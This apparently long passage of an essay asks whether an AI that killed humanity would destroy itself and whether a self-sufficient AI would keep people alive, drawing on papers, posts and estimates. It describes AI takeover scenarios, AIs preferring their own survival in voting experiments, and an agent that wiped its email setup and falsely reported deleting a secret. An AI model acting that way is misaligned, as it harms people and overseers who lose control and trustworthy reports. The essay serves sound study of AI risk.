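Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad discusses, are trying to remove the motive by training agents to have no preference about how long they run. The agents collect coins in a small grid world, where pressing a button makes the game last longer. The researchers compare an agent's coins with the most it could have collected in a game of that length, and they want the agent to end up in long and short games equally often. If this worked in a powerful AI, the AI would have no reason to kill people to avoid being switched off, but it would also have no reason to spare them just because it needs them to keep running.

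## Does the objection treat an AI as if it were a person?

The claim that an AI would commit suicide by killing everyone compares the AI to a person. A person has one life and makes decisions with a single mind. Most people also fear death, try to avoid obvious dangers and feel some loyalty to those who raised them. An AI might have none of these traits. If the self-destruction objection relies on them, it is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human motives, feelings or traits to something without evidence that it has them. Critics accuse the extinction argument of the same mistake.

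### Fear of death

The objection depends on the AI having a goal it can achieve only by staying in operation, not on the AI valuing its survival for its own sake, as people usually do. Many goals don't require the AI to stay in operation.

Suppose an AI's final goal is that nobody burns coal, oil or gas. If it killed everyone, nobody would ever burn them again, even if the AI broke down two weeks later. In his post for AI Impacts, Heninger says an AI with long-term goals needs to survive so that it can keep pursuing them. That is true of an AI that calculates digits of pi, because the calculation stops when the computers do, but it isn't true of the first AI, even though its goal covers the whole future.

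An AI that only has to finish a task by a deadline doesn't need to survive past it, and the deadline can even make killing everyone the better choice. Suppose an AI has to complete as many calculations as possible by a certain date and gives no weight to human life. If it kills everyone, it can take over their computers and work twice as fast, but the electricity fails after 14 days. The table shows how much it gets done, counting a day's work at its normal speed as 1.

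| Time until the deadline | If it leaves people alive | If it kills everyone |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 days | 10 | 20 |
| 28 days | 28 | 28 |
| 1 year | 365 | 28 |

The AI does better by leaving people alive if more than 28 days remain, but by killing them if fewer remain, even though it will break down soon afterwards.

Heninger replies that an AI without long-term goals also has less reason to seize resources. This is convincing for an AI with a fixed amount to do, such as fetching one cup of coffee, because thousands of extra computers would hardly help. It is less convincing for the AI in the table, which can use every computer it gets until the deadline. But a short deadline leaves little time to work out how to kill everyone, so goals with short deadlines are probably less dangerous than open-ended ones.

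Even an agent with no deadline can seek its own death, depending on how its designers set its rewards. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved this for an ideal agent that knows exactly how its world works and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. They define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing, so its total reward from then on is zero. The agent avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and it could get more than zero by surviving. If rewards are always negative, zero is the best total it can get, so it takes any action that leads to certain, immediate death.

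For example, an agent that expects a reward of 0.6 a day for ten days will score 6 if it carries on and 0 if it dies now. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, it will score −4 if it carries on and still 0 if it dies. In most models of this kind, subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change what the agent does, because all its options get worse by the same amount. Here the subtraction lowers only the score for staying alive.

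No real AI system is an ideal agent, and Martin and colleagues warn that it would be naive to expect all agents to behave this way. But an AI that only ever lost points, perhaps for each fault in a power grid, could have a reason to end its own operation without feeling despair. It would usually have no need to kill anyone, since it could switch itself off, but it could become dangerous if people kept switching it back on.

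*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers deliberately giving an AI the goal of being shut down, as a failsafe. An AI too weak to shut itself down would do useful work because people had promised to shut it down in return. An AI much more powerful than expected would shut itself down. The paper raises the worry that it might do so by blowing up the world. If an AI with this goal needed human engineers to keep running, that would be a reason to kill them, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts.

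Training could also produce the opposite mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose designers want it to shut itself down and give it some credit for each step towards doing so. If the agent comes to value the steps in themselves, it may stay on indefinitely to keep taking them. So we can't always predict from the designers' intended goal whether an AI will try to survive.

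### A single life

A trained AI model consists mainly of a large file of numbers, called its weights, which people can copy, store and run again years later, whereas nobody can restart a person who has died. Bostrom suggests that a population of advanced AIs might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate individuals, because they could swap memories and skills.

An AI with copies elsewhere has less reason to kill people who might switch one of them off, but the copies add little protection if they all depend on the same thing. Suppose ten copies in different buildings each have a 10 per cent chance of failing this year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. If they all fail when the electricity grid does, the chance of losing all ten is at least the chance that the grid fails. Killing the people who run the grids would stop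 every copy connected to those grids.

The stored files could last much longer. Magnetic tape can keep data for about 30 years in good conditions, and Microsoft has developed glass plates that it expects to remain readable for thousands of years. An AI that cared as much about the distant future as about next week might not mind a thousand-year pause. But a file can't load itself onto a computer, so if everyone were dead, the AI would need a machine with working chips and power that could start it again.

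It could prepare such a machine in advance. A sealed site with solar panels might run the AI for one month each year. If its chips wore out only while running, six years' worth of use would last 72 years, though other parts, such as batteries, would age anyway. The extra time would help an AI that had a few robots slowly building the industry it needed to become self-sufficient. Without robots, the AI would start up each year no more able to repair anything than before.

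An AI might overlook that wiping out people would leave nobody to restart it. If people had switched it off and restarted it thousands of times, it might predict that they would do so again. A person planning something similar would be less likely to make that mistake, because people have no experience of being restarted.

### Foresight

Some of Heninger's critics think an AI could ruin itself by accident. One commenter on his post wondered what the worst outcome might be from the smallest improvement on current AI, and compared it to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. In the commenter's scenario, an AI plays the part of an evil machine without thinking through the consequences. It takes over a large share of the world's computers, communications and power, and does terrible damage. Later it needs maintenance and tries to phone people who could do it, but nobody answers and the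 phones no longer work.

The AI in this story is named as a successor to ChaosGPT, which someone set up in 2023 using GPT-4 and a program that let it act without further prompting. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, writes on its page *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* that ChaosGPT was instructed to "Destroy humanity". ChaosGPT searched the internet for the most destructive weapon, found the Tsar Bomba, a 50-megaton nuclear bomb, and tweeted about it. PauseAI says it didn't get far because it wasn't that smart.

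ChaosGPT was never dangerous, but it is a useful example because its user gave it the goal of killing everyone. GPT-4 could have explained, if asked, that data centres need people to run them. That knowledge would protect people only if the system used it when deciding what to do, and an instruction to destroy humanity gives it no reason to. Premise 4 of the objection, that a capable AI would know it needed people, can therefore be true of a system that tries to kill them anyway.

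In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that damaged something it relied on. They gave several agents email accounts and control of their own virtual computers, and let twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make them misbehave. One researcher, who did not own the agent Ash, emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email.

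Ash had no tool for deleting emails. The researcher kept pressing, and Ash eventually offered to reset its whole email account, calling this a "nuclear" option. She approved it, then confirmed when Ash asked. Ash wiped the email setup on its own computer and could no longer use its mail. It said it had deleted the secret, but the owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website. He had to reinstall the setup by hand.

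Shapira and colleagues say Ash failed to understand how its actions would affect the rest of the system. Ash could have suggested changing the password, for instance. This is only one case, and the researcher pushed for the deletion and approved the reset twice, so we can't infer from it what an agent would do without such pressure. But it shows that an agent can break its own tools while following a request, fail to achieve the request's purpose and still report success. The damage was easy to repair because Ash's owner was there to do it.

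An AI's experience could also make it overconfident about its survival. Martin and colleagues studied AIXI, an idealized mathematical model of a learning agent that no computer could fully run. They proved that as long as AIXI survives, it becomes increasingly confident that it will keep surviving, whatever the real danger, because surviving is all it observes. But it can still expect to die if it does something it has never tried, so it wouldn't necessarily be overconfident about surviving if it killed everyone.

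Other experiments have tested whether AI agents can look after a resource they all need. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents running on the same model share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and then the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. Each agent can catch 10 tons a month without reducing the stock. If each catches 12 tons, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and they empty the lake in the third.

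Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the lake and two similar problems. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full twelve months in 53 per cent of runs, and many models exhausted it in the first month. The researchers concluded that most models failed because they didn't work out the long-term effects of what they took. The models did significantly better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

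These models are now old, and a much more capable AI probably would not miss something so simple. Lack of foresight is therefore mainly a concern with less capable systems that could still do enormous harm, and such systems might appear before any superintelligence does.

### One mind or many

A person can decide to stop doing something harmful, but many AIs might all see that they were destroying what they depended on and still be unable to stop, because none of them could protect it alone. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons.

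Suppose 100 AIs rely on the same human workforce. Each can gain 1 unit by taking some electricity or farmland away from people, but this reduces the workforce's output for the AIs by 5 units, a loss they all share equally. An AI that does this gains 1 unit and loses only 0.05, but if all 100 do it, each gains 1 and loses 5. If the losses are large enough, the workforce could collapse even though no AI decided to kill anyone.

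In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a problem like this with electricity. Four copies of the same model each managed a household that produced some of its own power and could draw more from a shared reserve. The copies were told to keep their own operations going for as long as the run lasted, and warned that drawing heavily on the reserve could reduce its future capacity. They weren't told to cooperate and couldn't communicate.

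The reserve refilled a little each round, fastest when it was half full. All three models tested kept it in good condition when it could refill as fast as the agents needed power, and drained it when it couldn't. In the scarcest of the main settings, the four agents together needed 11 units a round and the reserve could replace at most about 9. The reserve ran almost dry in 29 of 30 runs. More than 90 per cent of the shortfall came in the second half of the run, so the agents had protected their early supply by using up what they would need later.

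They could have avoided this by using a little less power or contributing more to the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what ideal agents would do if each cared only about its own supply. Agents that valued each round 5 per cent less than the one before kept the reserve healthy, but agents that valued it 10 per cent less ran it down. At those rates, a loss ten rounds away counts about 60 per cent and 35 per cent as much as a loss now. In this model, therefore, selfish agents would drain the reserve only if they were also impatient enough.

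The real agents behaved like the more impatient ideal ones, though the experiment doesn't show whether they were impatient, misunderstood how the reserve refilled, or failed to coordinate. More reasoning greatly reduced the problem for the Gemini model but didn't help the GPT or Grok models. The agents also had less at stake than an AI whose power station was about to fail. When the reserve was empty, they got electricity from the ordinary grid at a higher cost, so running out never switched them off.

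Communication doesn't always solve the problem either. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five GovSim agents discuss laws, write them as computer programs and vote on them. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round and was permanently eliminated if it ran short. In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could support only four agents. They could save the others by removing one member early, but even with laws and votes, only one group in 40 lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving.

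The agents did think of the solution. Across all versions of the game, about 17 per cent of their proposals would have removed someone the voters could identify in advance, but they passed fewer than 2 per cent of those proposals. In seven of the eight models, agents were less willing to vote for their own removal than for someone else's. When a law written by one Qwen model turned out to remove another agent, the model voted for it 85 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the law turned out to remove the model itself.

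This is a problem for premise 5, which says that an AI would care enough about continuing to exist that it would hold back. In Rehm's game, the agents' preference for their own survival made it harder for the group to survive. If AIs faced a shortage of power or spare parts, some might have to shut down so that the rest could keep the shared system working, and each would have a reason to want the others to shut down first.

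The preference wasn't fixed, however. In a separate test, Rehm kept the law the same and added a short note to the instructions. Depending on the note, agents voted for their own removal between 2.5 and 91 per cent of the time, and notes about duty to the community raised the figure a lot. Giving the agents more time to reason, or a reserve of resources at the start, increased the number of groups that survived without starvation from one in 40 to 11 in 40.

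A defender of the objection can say that more capable AIs would be better at making and keeping agreements. They might inspect one another's programs or agree on a system that automatically punishes cheating. That may be right, though better reasoning isn't always enough. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites an experiment in which models built for reasoning were more likely than other models to leave the punishing of cheats to someone else.

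The problem would disappear if all the AIs had exactly the same goal, since none could gain at another's expense. But AIs running on the same model can still have different goals. Bracale Syrnikov's agents were copies of one another, yet they competed because each was instructed to protect its own supply. A single AI that already controlled all the others would also avoid the problem, so the objection is more reliable for one dominant AI than for many competing ones.

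### Gratitude

Some people compare AIs to grown children, who rarely murder their parents. The comparison assumes that AIs would feel something like gratitude. These people add that humans do more than any other animal to save other species, so an AI more intelligent than people might be kinder still.

Human children become attached to their parents partly because evolution favoured families that looked after one another. An AI has no such history, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt that intelligence would produce the same attachment. Parents and children also need each other at different times and live under laws that punish murder. An AI could still care about people, but someone who expects it to has to explain where that concern would come from, and calling AIs our children doesn't explain it.

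Gratitude could matter even while an AI still needed people. An AI that kept people alive only for their work might calculate that it needed 50 million of them and let everyone else starve. If it overlooked a few hundred people who knew how to make an essential chemical, its chip factories would stop. By then, the remaining workers might rely on the AI for food and clean water, and many could die when it broke down. A grateful AI would have kept more people alive than it thought it needed, which would have protected it from its own mistake.

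A cautious AI might also keep extra workers as insurance against gaps in its knowledge. So the objection can explain, without assuming gratitude, why an AI would keep people alive. But an AI without gratitude could keep only a small number of people, and the objection doesn't show how it would treat them.

### Does the extinction argument make the same mistake?

Yann LeCun, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the philosopher Michael Huemer say that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human ambition onto machines. LeCun argues that natural selection gave humans their desire to dominate. Pinker argues that being intelligent is different from wanting something, so a very intelligent machine wouldn't automatically want to take over the world.

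Bostrom agrees that intelligence and goals are separate, and he also warns against anthropomorphism. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists seem to have assumed that an alien with a completely different evolutionary history would find human women attractive. Bostrom thinks an AI could be even less like us than an alien, because an alien would at least have evolved.

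The strongest version of the extinction argument therefore relies on an AI's goals and the means of achieving them. According to Dineen's chapter summary, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI wouldn't share "our evolved fear of death" but would find it hard to achieve its goals without power. An AI might then seek its own automatic power supply because people could cut off the one they controlled. This reasoning doesn't require the AI to have ambition, resentment or a love of freedom.

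LeCun and Pinker are right to criticize the cruder story, in which an AI decides to rule the world because any sufficiently intelligent being would want to. Their criticism is weaker against the argument from goals and means, but that argument depends on the assumptions that an AI has fairly stable goals, plans far ahead and gives people little weight. Few people behave like this, so it is odd to call these assumptions a projection of human nature. They better describe the imaginary decision-makers in economics textbooks, and an AI might not fit that description either.

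The self-destruction objection makes most of the same assumptions as the extinction scenarios it disputes. An AI too disorganised to plan a takeover might also be too disorganised to protect its power supply. Someone who thinks AIs won't pursue goals consistently can't rely on those goals to keep them from wiping people out.

PauseAI offers a different answer to LeCun, based on selection. People copy the AI models they find useful and abandon the rest. PauseAI argues that if people try enough variations, at least one will try to preserve itself, and that one could take over. But customers are unlikely to choose a model that refuses to be switched off, so this kind of selection could just as easily work against self-preservation. The argument would be much stronger for AIs that could copy themselves without anyone's permission, because those that were better at surviving would become more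 common.

### What AI may have learned from us

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and nobody gives them one simple final goal. This casts doubt on Bostrom's 2012 view that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. Bostrom did allow that an AI made by copying a human brain might inherit human motives. A language model could pick up some human habits without copying a brain, because it learns to continue sentences by people who were frightened, loyal, jealous or ambitious.

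*Existential Indifference* suggests that this is the most likely reason current models sometimes act to protect themselves. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and the shutdown experiments can't yet distinguish it from the others. But if it is right, saying that an AI behaves as if it wanted to live isn't always anthropomorphism, because there would be evidence for the claim.

Only some human habits would support the objection. A model that had learned to avoid death might be more careful with its power supply, and one that had learned gratitude might protect people even when it didn't need them. But people have also written a great deal about revenge and murder-suicide, and a model might learn from that too. PauseAI similarly says that a language model could mimic a helpful mentor or a ruthless dictator.

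Learned habits may also be easy to change. Rehm's agents became far more willing to remove themselves after reading one extra sentence, which would be very unusual in a person who feared death. An AI that protected itself in one situation might therefore sacrifice itself in another, and take people with it if that seemed to fit the role it was playing. Nobody knows whether more capable systems will have more stable motives.

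### The objection without the human traits

The objection doesn't depend on an AI fearing death, having only one life or feeling gratitude. It can be stated as a prediction about an AI whose goal requires it to keep operating for a long time. If the AI understands that its machinery will fail without people, and acts on this, it will usually serve that goal better by keeping enough people alive to maintain the machinery. Exceptions include an AI that people are about to replace, and one that expects other AIs to destroy the machinery whatever it does.

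This version treats the AI as a planner rather than a person. It is a sound argument about a single, well-informed superintelligence that still needs human labour. It doesn't apply to an AI whose goal would stay achieved after the AI stopped working, and it is unreliable for a careless AI or many competing ones. In those cases, as the podcast speaker argued, some people might still survive if the AI broke down before it had killed everyone.

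## Would an AI that no longer needs people have reasons to keep them?

Once machines can run the power stations and chip factories, an AI could kill everyone and keep going, so the self-destruction objection no longer applies. But people might still be worth keeping, or at least not worth the trouble of killing.

### Trading with something better at everything

People might still have work to sell, even to an AI that did every job better than they could. Suppose an AI has a machine that can either grow grain or repair equipment, and a person can do both jobs, but more slowly.

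| Output per hour | AI's machine | Person |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grain | 100 kg | 1 kg |
| Repairs | 10 | 2 |

The AI has no use for grain itself and wants as many repairs as possible. If its machine spends an hour on repairs, the AI gets 10 repairs. If the machine spends that hour growing 100 kg of grain instead, and the AI trades the grain to people at 4 kg per repair, the AI gets 25. A person who spends an hour on repairs gets 8 kg of grain, compared with 1 kg from farming. Both sides gain, even though the machine is better than people at both jobs.

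This works because the AI gives up 10 kg of grain it could have grown for each repair the machine does, while the person gives up only half a kilogram per repair. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in repairs because she gives up less grain to do each one.

The economist Noah Smith applies this idea to AI in a 2024 Noahpinion post, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he republished in 2026. In his example, a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. It still makes sense to use the human doctor, because using the AI would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering. Smith argues that cheaper computing wouldn't change this, because people in a richer world would keep finding more valuable uses for AI.

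He claims only that plentiful, well-paid human work is possible, and he assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits. An AI that had taken over would offer people much worse terms. Comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade but not how they share the gains, as the economics website Econlib points out. In the grain example, any price between half a kilogram and 10 kg per repair leaves both better off, and an AI that could dictate the price would pay close to the minimum. It might also pay nothing, since *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* notes that trade is unnecessary for anyone who can force people to work or take what they have.

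### What a worker costs to keep

In the grain example, both the machine and the person already exist, but an AI in control of the world could decide whether to keep both. Suppose the land and energy that support one person could instead run a second machine for 20 hours a day. The person does 16 repairs in an eight-hour day, and the machine would do 200. The AI would get far more repairs by taking the land and letting the person starve. But if the same land could support either one machine or 100 people, the people would do 1,600 repairs a day, and the AI would do better to keep them, even after paying them 4 kg for each repair.

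Yudkowsky makes this reply in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He accepts comparative advantage and illustrates it with two countries trading hot dogs and buns, but points out that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but, he writes, "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on."

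Smith largely agrees. He says energy is the resource that people and AI would compete for, and that if more energy could always be turned into more computing power, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. He therefore favours laws to stop data centres from using too much land and energy. But he thinks such laws might be unnecessary, because chips are expensive and hard to make for reasons that have little to do with energy.

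Some rough figures suggest how long a shortage of chips would protect people. The world has about 0.6 hectares of farmland per person, much of it poor pasture. Covered with solar panels, that land could generate around 220 kilowatts, enough to run and cool more than 100 of today's AI chips. It's hard to think of a job a person could do for a self-sufficient AI that would be worth more to it than 100 extra chips.

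But the AI would need all the world's farmland for solar panels only if it had enough chips to use the power. Fifty million chips would need only about 2,000 square kilometres of panels, less than the area of Luxembourg. It would take more than a trillion chips to use the power from all the world's farmland, so their number would have to double about 15 times. An AI that had only just become self-sufficient would have little use for most farmland, but one that had kept growing for decades might want all of it.

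Secure property would protect people better than work would. If the AI couldn't take the land, it would have to buy or rent it, and the owners could live on the rent without doing repairs. But most people own no farmland, and ownership is worth something only if someone can enforce it against the AI.

### What happened to the horses

Both sides of this argument cite horses. Horses were good at pulling things, but motor vehicles still replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Smith attributes the fall to competition for resources, since the city land used for stables and the time people spent looking after horses had become more valuable for other purposes.

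Soares uses the same example in *But why would the AI kill us?* to answer the objection that people don't kill all the cows. He says cows have survived partly because nobody can yet turn the same material into something more useful, and that their numbers might also collapse once laboratories can grow meat.

An optimist can reply that horses did not go extinct. The United States now has roughly 7 million of them, mostly for riding and sport. Tens of thousands more run wild in the American West, where a 1971 law protects them. Soares accepts that many horses are still around, but says this is because some people like having them. Their history suggests that affection can give much more lasting protection than usefulness does.

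People are better protected than horses were, because they own property and can strike, vote and go to court. But people might also build a rival to the AI, which could give it a reason to get rid of them that humans never had with horses.

The number of horses fell partly because people bred fewer of them. An AI in no hurry could let the human population shrink in the same way over a century or two, without killing anyone.

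### Wolves, monkeys and bees

In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves wander among groups of monkeys called geladas. The wolves could easily eat the young monkeys but usually hunt rodents, which they catch more often when the monkeys are around. The monkeys may also benefit if the wolves keep other predators away. People have a similar relationship with honeybees, which sting but also pollinate crops.

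Some optimists infer from mutualism, a relationship between two species that benefits both, that very unequal species can live together and that an AI might keep people for benefits it hadn't yet discovered. They add that a more powerful AI would find it easier both to cooperate with people and to destroy them, so they see no reason to expect it to favour destruction.

Greater power would also make people easier to replace, though. A wolf can't design a better way to flush out rodents, but Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would take people apart once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner. *Its Favorite Things*, a page in the online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, similarly says that humans "aren’t the most efficient solution to almost any problem".

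Bees are a less reassuring example than they seem. Beekeepers look after about 100 million hives of honeybees, but many wild bee species have declined as farms have replaced their habitat. Wild mammals have fared even worse under human power. They now make up only about 4 per cent of all mammals by weight, and people and livestock make up the rest. An AI that wanted to keep people in case they proved useful could also keep just a small breeding population.

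### People as a source of information

*AI Needs Us?* argues that an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would preserve people, because it could not learn everything about them otherwise. Human society may be so complicated that no simpler model can predict it, in which case the AI would have to watch what happened. Tiny causes can have large effects even on a billiard table. To predict where a ball will go after nine collisions, you would have to allow for the gravitational pull of someone standing nearby.

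One commenter replied that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to keep computing them, so an AI with this motive might turn people into computers. The post's author answered that a superintelligent AI would prefer to study more complex things. Another commenter pointed out that such an AI could create things more interesting to study than people, since nobody designed people to be interesting.

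Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the AI would have this motive. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they reject the idea that any sufficiently smart AI would value novelty and variety as people do. An AI might still investigate whatever helped it reach its goals, but it could stop studying people once it knew enough. People's unpredictability would also be a reason to control them, particularly while they could still cause trouble.

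Even an AI that wanted to study people wouldn't need eight billion of them. A random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate a trait's frequency to within about one percentage point. Studying how cities and economies work would take more people, but probably millions rather than billions.

### The cost of a war

People would fight back, so an AI could lose a lot by trying to kill them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose to make peace more attractive by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They start from present law, under which companies own their AI systems and can delete them. In their model, people and AIs can each either attack, by trying to destroy or permanently disempower the other side, or leave the other side alone.

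| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI and people face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful.

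A treaty would not solve the problem, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as computing power in return for a cure for a disease. Salib and Goldstein suppose that every deal is worth 3 to each side and that the two can keep trading until one attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking at the start.

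This leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. That is true only if the impatience is slight. If an AI values each deal 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3,000 to it, and it does better to attack. Trading is better if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per deal, which is plausible if there are billions of deals a year. Even then, a side that expects the other to attack does better by attacking, so contracts make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

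The figure of 5,000 is a more serious problem when the AI is self-sufficient. Such an AI could keep creating wealth after it won, but the figure includes continuing wealth only from trade and a single prize from victory. If the AI had passed Cotra's threshold of supremacy, it would produce more without people than with them.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge much of this. They limit their argument to moderately powerful AIs, for which war would be very risky, and accept that it fails if people have nothing left to offer. They think comparative advantage could keep human work valuable for a long time. They also note that peace depends on trade having no fixed end. If both sides knew that human work would be worthless by a certain date, each would have a reason to attack before the other did.

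They cite research on Indian cities as evidence that trade reduces violence. Cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. But the two groups were much closer to each other in power than people would be to an AI that could easily win a war.

The last survivors may be better protected than everyone else, because finding small groups in forests and on remote islands could take much more effort per person than killing people in cities. The AI also wouldn't have to kill them to be safe. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that it could assign several superintelligent guards to every human. But the survivors would still die if the AI's industry made the whole planet too hot to live on.

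### A very small amount of concern

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He estimated that leaving people alive would require an AI to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, mainly because keeping the Earth habitable would slow its expansion a little. A trillionth of humanity's present income is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks human societies would spend far more than that on many things, including respect for gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. With so small a share of the AI's resources involved, a very slight preference either way could decide whether people lived or died.

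In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky replies to people who think an AI would spare the Earth just because the solar system is so big. He compares the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches the Earth to $77 out of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault won't send you $77 merely because he can afford it. This is a good answer to an argument from size alone, but Christiano also expects the AI to care a little about people. In his argument, the AI's vast resources matter only because it could act on that concern with a small share of them.

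Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. Christiano thinks preferences form in messy ways, so there are many ways an AI might come to care a bit about the civilisation that created it. Christiano seems more likely to be right about systems that learn from human writing, which is full of concern for people. It's less clear that this slight concern would last while an AI rewrote itself or designed its successors.

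The two also disagree about what the AI would do with its concern. Soares thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of us, which he doesn't count as sparing us. He compares such an AI to people who want to preserve nature but would remove the suffering of wild animals if they could.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, he and Yudkowsky imagine other ways slight concern could go wrong. An AI might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might value nearly all living things equally and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Or it might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s. These examples are good reasons to doubt that slight concern would give people a good future, but weaker reasons to think it would leave no survivors,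 since several of them leave people alive in bad conditions.

Christiano still thought an AI takeover had roughly a 50 per cent chance of involving billions of deaths. In his view, the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover is a conflict between powerful AIs, in which a slight concern for people might not be enough to make any of them slow down.

### How many people would die?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

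| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Other estimate |
|---|---:|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die on average |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically changed | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

In his figures for the takeover itself, Greenblatt assumes that industry doesn't kill everyone. If people do not go extinct, he expects about 35 per cent of them to die on average. Combining this with a 25 per cent chance of extinction gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 per cent, which he rounds to half of everyone now alive.

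His estimate for extinction depends heavily on whether AIs would have a motive to keep people alive. He assumes that AIs with all the power and no such motive would end up killing everyone, probably through industrial growth. But he puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85 per cent, and thinks it would be enough to save people about four times in five. The motive could be self-interest, since an AI might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for having kept people alive.

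A reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance that AIs would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If the rest of Greenblatt's reasoning stayed the same, that would raise the chance of extinction from 25 per cent to roughly 85 per cent or more. No good evidence exists about how much superintelligent AIs would care, so the disagreement is mostly between informed guesses.

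The answer also depends on the definition of extinction. Redwood Research counts extinction only if the takeover leads to everyone's death within 300 years, and doesn't count people as dead if they agree to have their brains scanned and run as software. An AI that boiled the oceans but kept some people alive in a shelter would not have caused extinction either.

All of these estimates start after people have lost control, and being spared would not give it back. If an AI kept people because it was fond of them or curious about them, their lives would depend on its staying that way. Trade and the losses an AI would suffer in a war could preserve some human power, because they depend on what people can offer or threaten. But those are also the reasons that weaken most as an AI becomes able to do without people and win a war against them.

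Some of the other reasons would protect very few people. Ten thousand survivors, about one in every 800,000 people alive today, might be enough to keep the species going and give an AI something to study. That number might also satisfy an AI that slightly wanted humanity to continue, but an AI that cared slightly about each person would have a reason to save the other eight billion as well.
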